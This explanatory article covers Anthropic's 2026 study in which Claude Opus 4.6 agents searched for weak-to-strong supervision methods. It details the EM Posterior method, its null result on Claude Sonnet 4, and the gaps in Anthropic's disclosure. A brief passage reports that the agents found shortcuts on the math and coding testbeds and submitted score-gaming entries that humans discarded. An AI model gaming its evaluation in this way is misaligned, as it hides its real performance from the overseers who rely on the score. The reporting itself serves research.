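# The failure of a training method found by Claude to improve Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, April 2026)

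## Background: the experiment in which Claude beat the human researchers

On 14 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, working by themselves for five days, had far outscored two of its researchers on an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. The problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the copies' best score was 0.97 and the researchers reached 0.23, on a scale where 1 is the ceiling. Anthropic then tried one of the winning methods on its own model Claude Sonnet 4 and saw no statistically significant gain.

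### Weak-to-strong supervision

Companies train chat assistants partly on human judgments. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that raters pick. This works as long as the rater can tell which answer is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, gave the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether such code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. The raters would then be the weak party, training a more capable system with labels that are often wrong.

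OpenAI's team had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they had a small model stand in for the human and a large model stand in for the superhuman AI. They fine-tuned the small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained the large model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels alone. Training a more capable model using only labels from a less capable one is called weak-to-strong supervision. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to measure how well the student could have done with them.

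Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always did better than their teachers, even though training rewards a student for reproducing its teacher's labels, mistakes included. They explain this by proposing that a large model has already learned, from the text it first trained on, a decent internal notion of things like whether an answer is correct. Flawed labels can be enough to teach the model to use that notion, and the teacher's particular mistakes may be harder to learn than the notion itself. On this view, the teacher only has to elicit (bring out) abilities the student already has.

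The results depended heavily on the task. On standard language tests, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised the figure to nearly 80%. On the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, training without that term recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's blog post on the same work, acknowledged that the confidence term did not solve this problem. Judging chat answers was therefore the hard case from the beginning, and Anthropic later set its agents to work on that task. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both the OpenAI paper and the Anthropic study.

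The analogy is imperfect because the laboratory problem is easier than the real one in two ways. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a future model will probably understand human behavior very well, and so may find human errors easier to copy than today's student models find the errors of a small model. They also noted that today's models have read a great deal of text by people who are competent at these tasks. No such examples would exist for superhuman skills, which might therefore be harder to bring out.

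### The score

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It needs three numbers, all measured on the same test: the score of the weak teacher, the score of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling, which is the score of a student trained on correct labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that ran its own version of the OpenAI experiment, writes it as:

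PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Invented scores can illustrate how PGR works. If the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the ceiling is 80%, the gap is 20 points. The researchers' student, at 64.6%, would have closed 4.6 of those points, for a PGR of 4.6 / 20 = 0.23, and would be a little better than its teacher. The agents' student, at 79.4%, would have closed 19.4 points, for a PGR of 0.97, and would be almost level with a student that had seen the right answers. A method can also do harm, and a student that fell to 58% would have a PGR of −0.1.

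Because PGR is a ratio, it can make small differences look large. One extra point of accuracy raises PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.2 when the gap is 5. PGRs from different tests or pairs of models are therefore hard to compare.

Computing a PGR also requires the correct labels, which the experimenters have but people supervising a superhuman model would lack. Having them makes automated research much easier, because an agent can try any method, submit the student's answers and get back a single number. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report behind Anthropic's announcement, calls such a problem "outcome-gradable" and notes that most of today's alignment research is not.

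EleutherAI had already tried some fairly obvious ways to improve on plain training: altering the training objective, discarding labels that looked suspicious and having the student relabel its own training data. Its teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and came from the Qwen1.5 series, which Anthropic's team would also use. The student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. None of the methods consistently beat plain training, and the group suspected that plain training already brought out nearly all of the student's ability. The tests covered ordinary language tasks but not chat preferences, where OpenAI had found far more room for improvement.

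### Models and data

Wen and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. "Base" means that the student had been through general training on text but none of the later training that turns a model into an assistant. It has only 4 billion parameters, but according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it beats the previous generation's 7-billion-parameter base model on more than half of the benchmarks. The team wanted a wide gap between the two models, a teacher that did better than guessing, and quick experiments. With models of this size, each training run took under two hours.

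They built three testbeds, each a long list of yes-or-no judgments. In the chat testbed, the model picks the better of two answers to a user's request. In the math and coding testbeds, it decides whether a proposed solution is right. Each testbed has separate data for training the teacher and the student, plus two test sets. The in-distribution test set resembles the training data. The out-of-distribution test set comes from a different source and is meant to detect whether the student has learned only patterns specific to its training data.

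For chat, the training data and the in-distribution test come from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections from the chip company NVIDIA. For HelpSteer3, three to five people compared each pair of answers independently, without help from language models, and the published collection has more than 40,000 comparisons (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). The out-of-distribution test combines two other benchmarks, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In RM-Bench, both answers come from the same strong model, but one contains a subtle error, such as the claim that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement (it illustrates superposition). The answers also vary in length and formatting. When the wrong answer looked better, even a leading model for predicting human preferences was right only 46.6%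 of the time, worse than chance. RewardBench 2 uses new questions collected from people, and existing models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first edition. A student that had only learned that people like long, tidy answers should do badly on the out-of-distribution test.

The math testbed uses a set of about 17,000 competition problems with whole-number answers, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released with *DAPO* (2025). Its out-of-distribution test uses the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, a hard American school competition. The coding problems come from *TACO* (2023), a collection of 26,443 programming exercises. Training and the in-distribution test use the easy and medium problems, and the out-of-distribution test uses the harder ones.

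Wen and colleagues took care to remove cues that would let a model guess the labels. In the coding data, for example, right and wrong solutions are equally common at every level of difficulty, so a model cannot improve its score by guessing that solutions to hard problems are wrong. But on math and coding, the agents kept finding ways to get the labels right that used neither the teacher's labels nor the student's abilities. So the team let the agents search only on the chat testbed, and used math and coding afterwards to check whether a method found on chat worked elsewhere.

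### The agents

Claude Opus 4.6 was a recent model at the time. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives its release date as 5 February 2026 and ranks it second of the 155 models Epoch AI was tracking that day. Anthropic calls a copy of the model equipped to do research an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. Each of the nine AARs had a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where it could write code and train models. The AARs posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store so that they could build on each other's work. They started with the code for the human researchers' methods.

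The correct labels stayed outside the sandboxes. To score a method, an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Agents could do this any number of times, so they could try many variants and keep whatever raised the score, which was the same score Anthropic later reported. Wen and colleagues admit that this makes their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data that researchers consult while still tuning a method. Some of the 0.97 may reflect that tuning.

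People gave the agents very little guidance. Each agent got a different starting direction. The team called these directions "very ambiguous and short", as quoted in *Import AI 454*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Clark, 2026). One agent was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, in which a model learns from labels it produces itself. Another was to use interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, and a third was to change how much weight each training example carries.

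These hints improved the results. The team also ran nine agents without them, and had Claude sort every idea the agents proposed into eleven families. The agents without hints soon concentrated on a few families, mainly self-training, in which a student learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished lower, though still at almost three times the human score. In development runs, which the team did not repeat at full scale, agents did worse when more detailed instructions made them propose, plan, code and test in a fixed order. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to check an idea with an experiment that used little compute before starting a full training run.

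People chose the problem, set the research directions, built the testbeds and the scoring server, and threw out entries obtained by gaming the score. Clark understates their contribution when he describes setting directions as the only meaningful human role in the research.

### The human baseline

The human side of the comparison was two of the study's authors, who spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

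- Training the student on all of the teacher's labels, which is the plain approach from the OpenAI paper.
- Training it only on the labels about which the teacher was confident.
- Unsupervised elicitation, which dispenses with the teacher.
- Critic training, in which the strong model learns by reinforcement to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge better.

They also measured how well the strong model did without any training when given a prompt that Anthropic had optimised for its own base models. The best PGR from any of these methods on the chat testbed was 0.23.

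The team knew the subject because its lead author, Jiaxin Wen, had led a well-regarded attempt at the third method a year earlier. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a model searched for a set of labels that were logically consistent and could be predicted from one another. Training on those labels worked as well as training on correct ones in tests of truthfulness and grade-school math.

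Still, this was a modest baseline. The two researchers were adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. The agents also worked for 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day would put in about 112 hours in a week.

### The result

Over five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents raised the PGR on the chat testbed from 0.23 to 0.97. Running Claude and training the models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, excluding the cost of building the environment.

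Besides the top-scoring method, Wen and colleagues describe five others that the agents found, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. Some are elaborate, but one that reached 0.68 is simple. It trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on the full set at half the learning rate, so that the doubtful labels cannot undo much of what the student learned from the good ones. It closely resembles the second method on the researchers' list, but scored nearly three times their best result. The researchers had evidently missed some easy gains in their seven days of tuning, which makes the agents' margin over them less surprising. This doesn't make the agents' methods any worse, since a student with a PGR of 0.97 has almost none of the gap left to recover.

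The experiment used two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Part of the work was done in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers and uses open-weight models for all its projects. A high PGR on Qwen did not show whether the agents' methods would also improve the models that Anthropic trains and sells. To find out, the team ran a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training infrastructure.

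## The method tried on Claude Sonnet 4 and what happened

Wen and colleagues tested a method called EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4. Their agents had found it on the chat testbed, where it reached a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong and trains the strong model on corrected ones. On Sonnet 4, the best version they tried gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

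Sonnet 4 replaced Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student, the model that gets trained. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had invented the method, and the authors describe moving it to Sonnet 4 themselves. They mention no agents searching for methods on Sonnet 4. The test therefore showed whether a finished method works on a new model. It gives no evidence about how good Sonnet 4 would be at research, or about what Opus 4.6 might have found if it had worked on Sonnet 4 from the start.

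### Learning from unreliable labels

EM Posterior addresses a problem that is older than language models. Scientists and companies often ask several people to label the same items, then have to decide whom to believe when the labels conflict. The simplest method is a majority vote, which treats every annotator as equally reliable. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) traces a better method to work by Dawid and Skene in the late 1970s.

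Dawid and Skene gave each annotator a table of error rates, such as how often that person answers B when the truth is A. They could have used these rates to work out how probable each answer was, but counting the errors required knowing the right answers. They knew neither, so their algorithm starts from a guess, computes how probable each answer is, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats. Statisticians call this expectation maximisation, or EM. The other half of the method's name, "posterior", means a probability revised in the light of evidence.

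The classic algorithm needs several annotators because it uses their agreements and disagreements to estimate who makes mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision has only one annotator, the weak teacher, and its labels alone don't show how accurate it is. If it labels half of the pairs A and half B, it could be a perfect teacher on data where A is the better answer half the time, or it could be picking at random. The agents' method therefore uses the strong model, before any training, as a second source to compare with the teacher.

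Dawid and Skene also assumed that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item. Ibrahim and colleagues describe later models that let the rates depend on how hard an item is. The agents' method does something similar. A small model may judge well when one of the two answers is nonsense, but do hardly better than chance when both are decent.

### How the method works

The method begins by measuring which answer the untrained strong model favours. It shows the model a user's request with two candidate answers, labelled A and B, and a prompt asking for the better one. This is a forced choice, because the reply has to be a single token, A or B. The model never actually has to reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the method can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" and take the difference of their logarithms:

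margin = log p(A) − log p(B)

This number is the preference margin. It is positive if the model gives A a higher probability than B, negative if it gives A a lower one, and zero if the two are equal. With natural logarithms, a margin of 1.39 means that the model gives A four times the probability of B.

A single margin is not very reliable, so the method takes several. In Wen and colleagues' example, it uses three differently worded prompts and shows the answers in both orders, which gives six margins per pair. The order matters because language models have position bias, a tendency to favour an answer based on its position in the prompt. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

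Averaging the margins from both answer orders cancels a constant position bias. Suppose a model favours one answer by a margin of 0.4 but also adds 1.0 to the margin of whichever answer comes first. The favoured answer then gets 1.4 when it comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, which average to 0.4. The method also keeps the spread of the six margins, because a preference that changes with the wording or the order deserves less trust.

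The method next estimates when the teacher errs. For each pair of answers, it records how confident the teacher was, the strong model's average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the average margin agrees with the teacher's label. From these it computes two rates: how often the teacher would pick A on such a pair if A were better, and how often it would pick A if B were better. A good teacher has a high first rate and a low second one. If the two are equal, the teacher's label carries no information.

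This estimate uses no correct labels. The method looks for the settings that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, allowing for either answer to be the better one. The fourth fact depends on the teacher's label, which the estimate is supposed to predict, so a textbook version would leave it out. The agents wanted a higher score, not a clean derivation, so the resulting "error rates" are probably best read as adjustable weights rather than measurements of how often the teacher is wrong.

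Bayes' rule then combines the two sources. The strong model's margins supply the prior, meaning the probability that A is better before anyone looks at the teacher's label. The teacher's label updates it. If the teacher picked A, the calculation is:

posterior for A = (r₁ × prior) / (r₁ × prior + r₂ × (1 − prior))

Here r₁ is how often the teacher picks A when A is better, and r₂ is how often it picks A when B is better. The method then slightly sharpens the confident posteriors and slightly softens the doubtful ones.

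Finally, the method trains the strong model on the posteriors and repeats the process. The trained student should judge the answers better than the untrained model did, so the method uses its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors and recompute the posteriors. It does this twice. In the pseudocode, each round of training starts from the untrained strong model, so the student does not carry over what it learned from the previous round's labels. At test time, the student answers without the model of the teacher's errors, which is needed only during training.

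Two earlier findings give some reason to expect this loop to help. Burns and colleagues found that students usually outperform their teachers, so the student's predictions should be a better guide than the labels it started from. In their 2025 paper on unsupervised elicitation, Wen and colleagues found that a model's own labels gave substantially better results than labels they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. They suspect that the model's labels fit better with how it already understands the task. Labels that EM Posterior has pulled towards the strong model's preferences might have the same advantage.

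The loop can also converge on a poor solution. Ibrahim and colleagues note that expectation maximisation is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves but that may be far from the best one. Which optimum it reaches depends on where it starts. EM Posterior starts from the untrained model's margins and has only two rounds to recover if they are poor.

### A worked example

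The numbers in this example are invented. The teacher has labelled A as the better of a pair, A and B. On pairs like this one, it picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better.

Suppose the strong model assigns a prior of only 0.20 to A and 0.80 to B. The posterior for A is then (0.7 × 0.20) / (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80) = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. B is now the more probable answer, so the label flips to B.

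If the strong model instead gives A a prior of 0.45, slightly favoring B, the two terms are 0.315 and 0.165, and the posterior for A is about 0.66. The strong model's preference for B is too weak to change the teacher's label.

The table shows more cases for the same teacher. Its priors are calculated from the margins, using the simplifying assumption that the probabilities of "A" and "B" add up to one.

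| Strong model's margin | Prior for A | Posterior for A | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.94 | 0.05 | 0.11 | B |
| −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.37 | B |
| −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 | tie |
| −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.66 | A |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.74 | A |

Only a prior below 0.30 overrules this teacher. That threshold falls as the teacher's reliability rises. It is 0.10 for a teacher that is right 90% of the time and 0.45 for one that is right 55% of the time. This is intended, since a good teacher should be hard to overrule.

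It also means that the method depends on the strong model having firm preferences. If every margin lies between −0.20 and 0.20, every pair that this teacher labels A gets a posterior between 0.66 and 0.74. No label flips, and the posteriors give the labels nearly equal weight. Training on them would be almost the same as training on the teacher's original labels, the plain approach that the agents had set out to beat. In practice, the method would still give more weight to labels that appear reliable, such as those where the teacher was confident, but it would no longer serve its purpose of correcting the teacher's labels.

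### The test on Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues describe the test in a single paragraph. They applied EM Posterior to train Sonnet 4 on a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat answers, with Anthropic's production training infrastructure. This was the same kind of task as in the chat testbed, but the student model, data and training systems were different.

They write that the idea carried over naturally enough in principle, but their best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was "within the noise floor", meaning a difference that size could easily come from chance. They did not publish the figures needed to judge how little a half-point difference can show for or against the method.

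The researchers blame the base model's forced-choice preference margins on production comparisons, which they call "too weak to drive meaningful label correction". The term "base model" suggests that they took the margins from Sonnet 4 before its training as an assistant, just as the method had used margins from Qwen3-4B-Base. They suspect the problem is how they elicited the preferences, since they tried only a single-token choice between A and B.

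The explanation fits the arithmetic in the worked example. When the margins are small, the labels barely change, so a student trained on them should get nearly the same score.

Small margins would also make the teacher's errors harder to estimate. If the priors are accurate, the teacher from the example will choose A for 66% of the pairs to which the strong model gives a prior of 0.9 for A (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and for 34% of the pairs with a prior of 0.1. A teacher that picked at random would choose A for 50% of both groups, so the method can distinguish the two teachers. If the strong model's priors all fell between 0.45 and 0.55, the first teacher's figures would fall between 48% and 52%, close to the random teacher's 50%. The method would then need far more data to determine whether the teacher is any good.

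"Weak" could also mean that the margins were large but had little to do with which answer is better. That would be worse for this method than small margins. The teacher's labels would show no relation to the strong model's preferences, so the method would treat the teacher as picking at random and replace decent labels with bad ones. The student would then probably get worse. A result near zero fits better with margins that were small and left the labels alone. This inference is fairly loose, because the authors report only their best configuration and a harmful one would not show up.

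The two faults would also need different fixes. If the margins were small but usually in the right direction, multiplying them by a constant might be enough. If they were uninformative, the team would need another way to elicit the model's knowledge.

Wen and colleagues had run into this problem before, in the unsupervised elicitation paper. They asked Llama 3 base models to judge answers using a carefully tuned prompt that contained no examples. On all three of their benchmarks, one of which was a set of chat preferences, accuracy was often no better than random guessing. They explain that without examples a base model lacks the context to understand the task.

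However, a model can answer a direct question poorly even when it has the knowledge. In the same paper's experiment on Sonnet 4, the team had the base model find a consistent set of labels for 5,000 pairs of chat answers, without any human labels. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then used the reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. On average, the two assistants did equally well. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

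So the base version of Sonnet 4 apparently had a good deal of knowledge about which chat answers people find helpful, and the right procedure could bring it out. This supports the authors' view that the problem in 2026 was elicitation, but it doesn't prove that view or show that EM Posterior could have used the knowledge. The 2025 experiment differed from the later test in important ways. It had no weak teacher, the model judged each pair in light of the labels on other pairs, and a reward model based on Claude Opus 4 graded the assistants.

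Wen and colleagues had also seen one of the agents' methods fail on the coding testbed, where the student's untrained judgments were poor.

The diagnosis would be more convincing with numbers to support it. The authors don't report the size of Sonnet 4's or Qwen's margins, or how often either model's preferences were right. They also don't report how many labels the method changed on the production data, or how many of those changes were correct. If it changed almost none, their explanation would be hard to doubt.

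### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic published two descriptions of this test on the same day, and they disagree about which method it tried.

| | News post (Anthropic) | Technical report (Wen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Method tried | The agents' "most effective method" | "One of" the agents' top-performing ideas, identified as EM Posterior |
| Score on the chat testbed | Gives 0.97 as the agents' final score | Lists EM Posterior at 0.78 |
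| Result on Sonnet 4 | No statistically significant improvement | +0.5 points, within the noise floor |
| What limited the trial | A "quite simple" scoring method and a single idea | Weak margins from a single-token choice between A and B |

EM Posterior was not the agents' most effective method by the technical report's figures. Another method in the same list scored 0.93, and the best run reached 0.97. The technical report is a better guide to what Anthropic tested than the news post, which names no method. The report names EM Posterior, points to the entry that describes it, and gives a diagnosis that makes sense for that method in particular.

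Most readers will have seen the news post's version. In his newsletter, Clark repeated that the researchers had applied "the most effective method" to Sonnet 4, under the label "Doesn't generalize". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* called it "the winning method" and reported that its effect had vanished in production. The article also gives the technical report's 0.5-point figure, and so attributes to the agents' best method a result that Wen and colleagues reported for EM Posterior.

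It is therefore safer to say that Anthropic tried one of the agents' best methods than that it tried the "winning method." EM Posterior scored 0.78 on the chat testbed, more than three times the human researchers' score, so its failure on Sonnet 4 is still disappointing. But the comparison between 0.97 in the laboratory and no improvement in production appears to combine the results of two different methods. A fair comparison would start from 0.78 and leave out the agents' scores of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, because both accounts attribute those scores to the top method.

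The difference matters because the agents' methods use the strong model in different ways. Of the five that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, only EM Posterior starts from the untrained model's choice between A and B. The method that scored 0.93 instead searches the model's internal activations for a pattern that reverses when the two answers swap places, as a representation of "this one is better" should. It gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher. After a first round of training, it makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make its judgments more confident and less dependent on the order of the answers. It combines sixteen students trained this way.

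A simpler method, with a PGR of 0.75, represents each example as a vector taken from inside the strong model. It keeps the half of examples whose labels best fit those vectors, for instance because similar examples have the same label. Of the two remaining methods, one uses the teacher's confidence and the other uses how much the student's error on each example falls during training.

Any of these might also have failed on Sonnet 4, but for a different reason, since none of them relies on the margins that Wen and colleagues found too weak. Neither account reports a trial of any of them on a Claude model.

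The "quite simple" scoring method mentioned in the news post is, according to the technical report, the forced choice that the training method uses to score pairs of answers before training begins. The phrase could be misread as meaning that Anthropic graded the finished model crudely, and The Decoder wrote that the researchers had tested only one simple "evaluation method". The report does not suggest that the final evaluation was crude or that a better one would have revealed a larger gain.

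### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Neither account gives enough detail for an outsider to judge how demanding the test was. The main omissions are these:

- **The weak teacher.** Anthropic does not say what supplied the labels, or how often they were right. A very good teacher would leave few errors to correct.
- **The size of the dataset.** The number of training pairs affects how well the method can estimate the teacher's errors, and the number of held-out pairs affects how precisely anyone can measure a gain.
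- **The baseline score.** The half point is an improvement on something, but the authors do not say whether that was the teacher, a student trained on the teacher's uncorrected labels, or some other model.
- **The PGR.** There is no ceiling score for Sonnet 4, so nobody can place the result on the scale that the rest of the study uses.
- **The number of configurations and random seeds.** "Best configuration" implies that there were several. The best of two is a different sort of result from the best of fifty, and repeated runs with different seeds would show how much the score moves by itself.
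- **The width of the noise floor.** The authors say that 0.5 points falls within it, but not whether it extends to 0.6 points or to 3.

It is also unclear whether the team limited what it could change between configurations. When it moved methods to the math and coding testbeds, it could tune the methods' settings but not add or remove parts. The technical report states no such rule for Sonnet 4.

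Some of these details may be commercially sensitive, but Anthropic has published comparable ones before, including the number of pairs and training episodes in the 2025 experiment on Sonnet 4. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August, shares two authors with the April study. Its main text cites that study but adds nothing about the Sonnet 4 test. Outside researchers can rerun the Qwen experiments with the code and data Anthropic released, but they cannot repeat the Sonnet 4 test without access to the model's weights and the company's own preference data.

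## First view: the trial was too limited to count against the method

Anthropic suggests that the trial was too small and too simple to show what the method could do. It wrote that the lack of improvement "might reflect limitations of this early trial, rather than something more fundamental". Wen and colleagues suspect "an elicitation failure on our part". On this view, Sonnet 4's base model contained more knowledge than the forced choice brought out.

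If they are right, the trial did not properly test the label correction central to EM Posterior, because the signal from the preferences it relies on was too weak. The team also tried only one of the agents' methods and one way of reading the model's preferences, and its measurement was too noisy to detect a small gain.

A single failure is some evidence about the agents' other methods, but not much. Suppose that, before the trial, someone thought the share of those methods that would work on Sonnet 4 was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. They would expect half of the methods to work. After seeing one fail, they would expect a third to work, by Laplace's rule of succession.

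### Whether the knowledge was there

The elicitation explanation holds only if the base version of Sonnet 4 contains information about which chat answers are better. The best evidence that it does is a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained an assistant from Sonnet 4 without human labels and, on average, matched the result of training with human labels.

Their work on Llama 3 shows that results can depend heavily on how the model is asked. On Alpaca, a set of chat preferences, direct questions did no better than guessing. Their search for consistent labels raised accuracy to 68.0% without using any correct labels, compared with 65.5% from training on labels from individual human annotators. Anyone who tried only direct questions would have concluded that the model knew nothing about which answers people prefer.

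For Sonnet 4, the team used a version of the procedure designed for long production examples. The base model first labeled every pair directly. The team then split the pairs into groups, trained a copy of the model on all the groups but one, and had that copy relabel the group left out. They did this for each group in turn, over several rounds. The process starts from quick judgments similar to those EM Posterior relies on, so it could still work when the model's direct preferences are weak, if later rounds can improve on them.

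EM Posterior also has later rounds, but its pseudocode appears to train the student on all the pairs and then use the student's predictions on those same pairs. A student that has just learned a wrong label can repeat it. Having each copy judge only pairs it was not trained on reduces that risk, and the team could also have tried this on Sonnet 4.

The 2025 results are less encouraging on difficult comparisons. The reward model that Wen and colleagues trained on Sonnet 4's own labels averaged 79% accuracy on RewardBench, a public test. That was 6% better than a reward model trained on 512 human labels, but worse than one trained on 5,000. On two of the hardest parts of the test, including one made up of difficult chat comparisons, most of the reward models they tried scored close to chance, though the Sonnet 4 model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The model's own labels apparently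 captured easy distinctions much better than fine ones. Anthropic has not described its production comparisons, but if they mostly pair answers of similar quality, they would be difficult too.

Some preferences cannot be elicited at all. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their procedure did no better than guessing, because a model's general idea of a good poem does not favor mentioning the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a later theoretical account of such methods, includes a more general result, a theorem that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to whatever process produced the data. Production labels may partly reflect a company's own rules about tone, length or refusals, which a base model could not guess.

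So even if Sonnet 4's base model had learned a lot about helpfulness in general, it may not have learned enough about the particular pairs in the 2026 test.

### Two ways of asking that the team did not try

Wen and colleagues name two alternatives to the forced choice that they did not explore. One is to let the model reason in writing before it picks a letter. In a forced choice, the model has to compare two long answers and express the result in the probabilities of the next token. If it first writes that answer B gets a date wrong, that sentence becomes part of the text from which it predicts the letter. The probability of "A" might then rise from 0.55 to 0.95, and the margin from 0.2 to about 2.9.

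*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports this sharpening in models that judge chat answers. It gives the spread of the probabilities for two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and reasoning concentrated the probabilities in every setting for both. When the models had to choose between two answers from RewardBench, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. When models scored the answers, reasoning lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons.

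Larger margins could therefore hurt EM Posterior, since a confident mistake would override a correct label from the teacher. The team could make mistakes less confident by sampling several lines of reasoning for each pair and averaging the verdicts, though this would take more compute. The findings may also not carry over, since Wang and colleagues used models already trained as assistants, and a base model may reason less reliably on request.

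The other alternative is "continuation logprobs". Wen and colleagues do not explain the phrase, but it normally means scoring each answer by the probability the model gives to its whole text as a continuation of the user's request. The model scores each answer without the other in its context, so their order cannot affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. This method also avoids lettered choices, which *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes as requiring a model to find the right answer and then match it to its symbol. A model that is bad at matching can pick the wrong letter even when it has found the right answer.

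Whole answers almost always produce large margins because small differences add up over many tokens. If two 300-token answers average log-probabilities of −1.00 and −1.02 per token, their totals differ by 6, which makes the first answer about 400 times as probable. Differences in length also produce large margins. At −1.00 per token, an answer of 310 tokens scores 10 lower than one of 300, however good it is. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens, but that shrinks the margin between the first two answers from 6 to 0.02.

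A more basic problem is that these probabilities measure how expected a text is, and a bland, wrong answer can be more expected than an unusual, good one.

Which format works better depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared lettered choices with whole-answer scoring on 22 models and eight benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene, the models averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with whole-answer scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with whole-answer scoring. Showing the models up to ten worked examples narrowed such gaps but often did not close them.

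Gaps of 36 points make it plausible that a poor format masked Sonnet 4's knowledge. But Lee and colleagues found that letters suit tasks that require explicit comparison of the options, and deciding which of two answers is more helpful looks like such a task. A chat answer is also a continuation of the user's request, so there is a case for either format. The team may already have been using the better one.

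### What half a point can show

A result is not statistically significant when chance could easily have produced it if the method did nothing. A method with a small real gain can also produce such a result, and the less precise the test, the larger the gain it can miss.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate the sampling error in a language model's test score. He treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n).

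Anthropic has not published the size or scores of its Sonnet 4 evaluation, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose that two models, one trained with EM Posterior and one without, each judge 2,000 comparisons and get about 70% right:

- Standard error of each score: √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) = 0.0102, or 1.02 points
- Standard error of the difference: √(1.02² + 1.02²) = 1.45 points
- 95% interval: ±1.96 × 1.45 = ±2.8 points

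A measured gain of 0.5 points would then have an interval from −2.3 to +3.3. The data would be consistent with a method that slightly lowers the score, has no effect, or adds three points.

Precision improves only with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take about 65,000 comparisons per model. Even then, a true gain of half a point would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured gain would fall below the true one as often as above it. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% would take about 132,000 comparisons, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

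These figures assume that the two models judge different questions. A test is more precise if both judge the same ones, because a hard question then lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. The gain in precision is larger when the two models' results agree more closely. If EM Posterior changed very few labels, the two models trained on nearly the same data and should agree on almost every question.

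If the correlation between their results is 0.9, they would differ on about 84 of the 2,000 comparisons, and a half-point gain would mean that the new student won 47 of those and lost 37. Tossing a coin 84 times often gives a split that uneven. The interval shrinks to ±0.9 points, and narrowing it to ±0.5 takes about 6,500 comparisons instead of 65,000. A company the size of Anthropic could run that many, so a half-point gain is not necessarily too small to measure.

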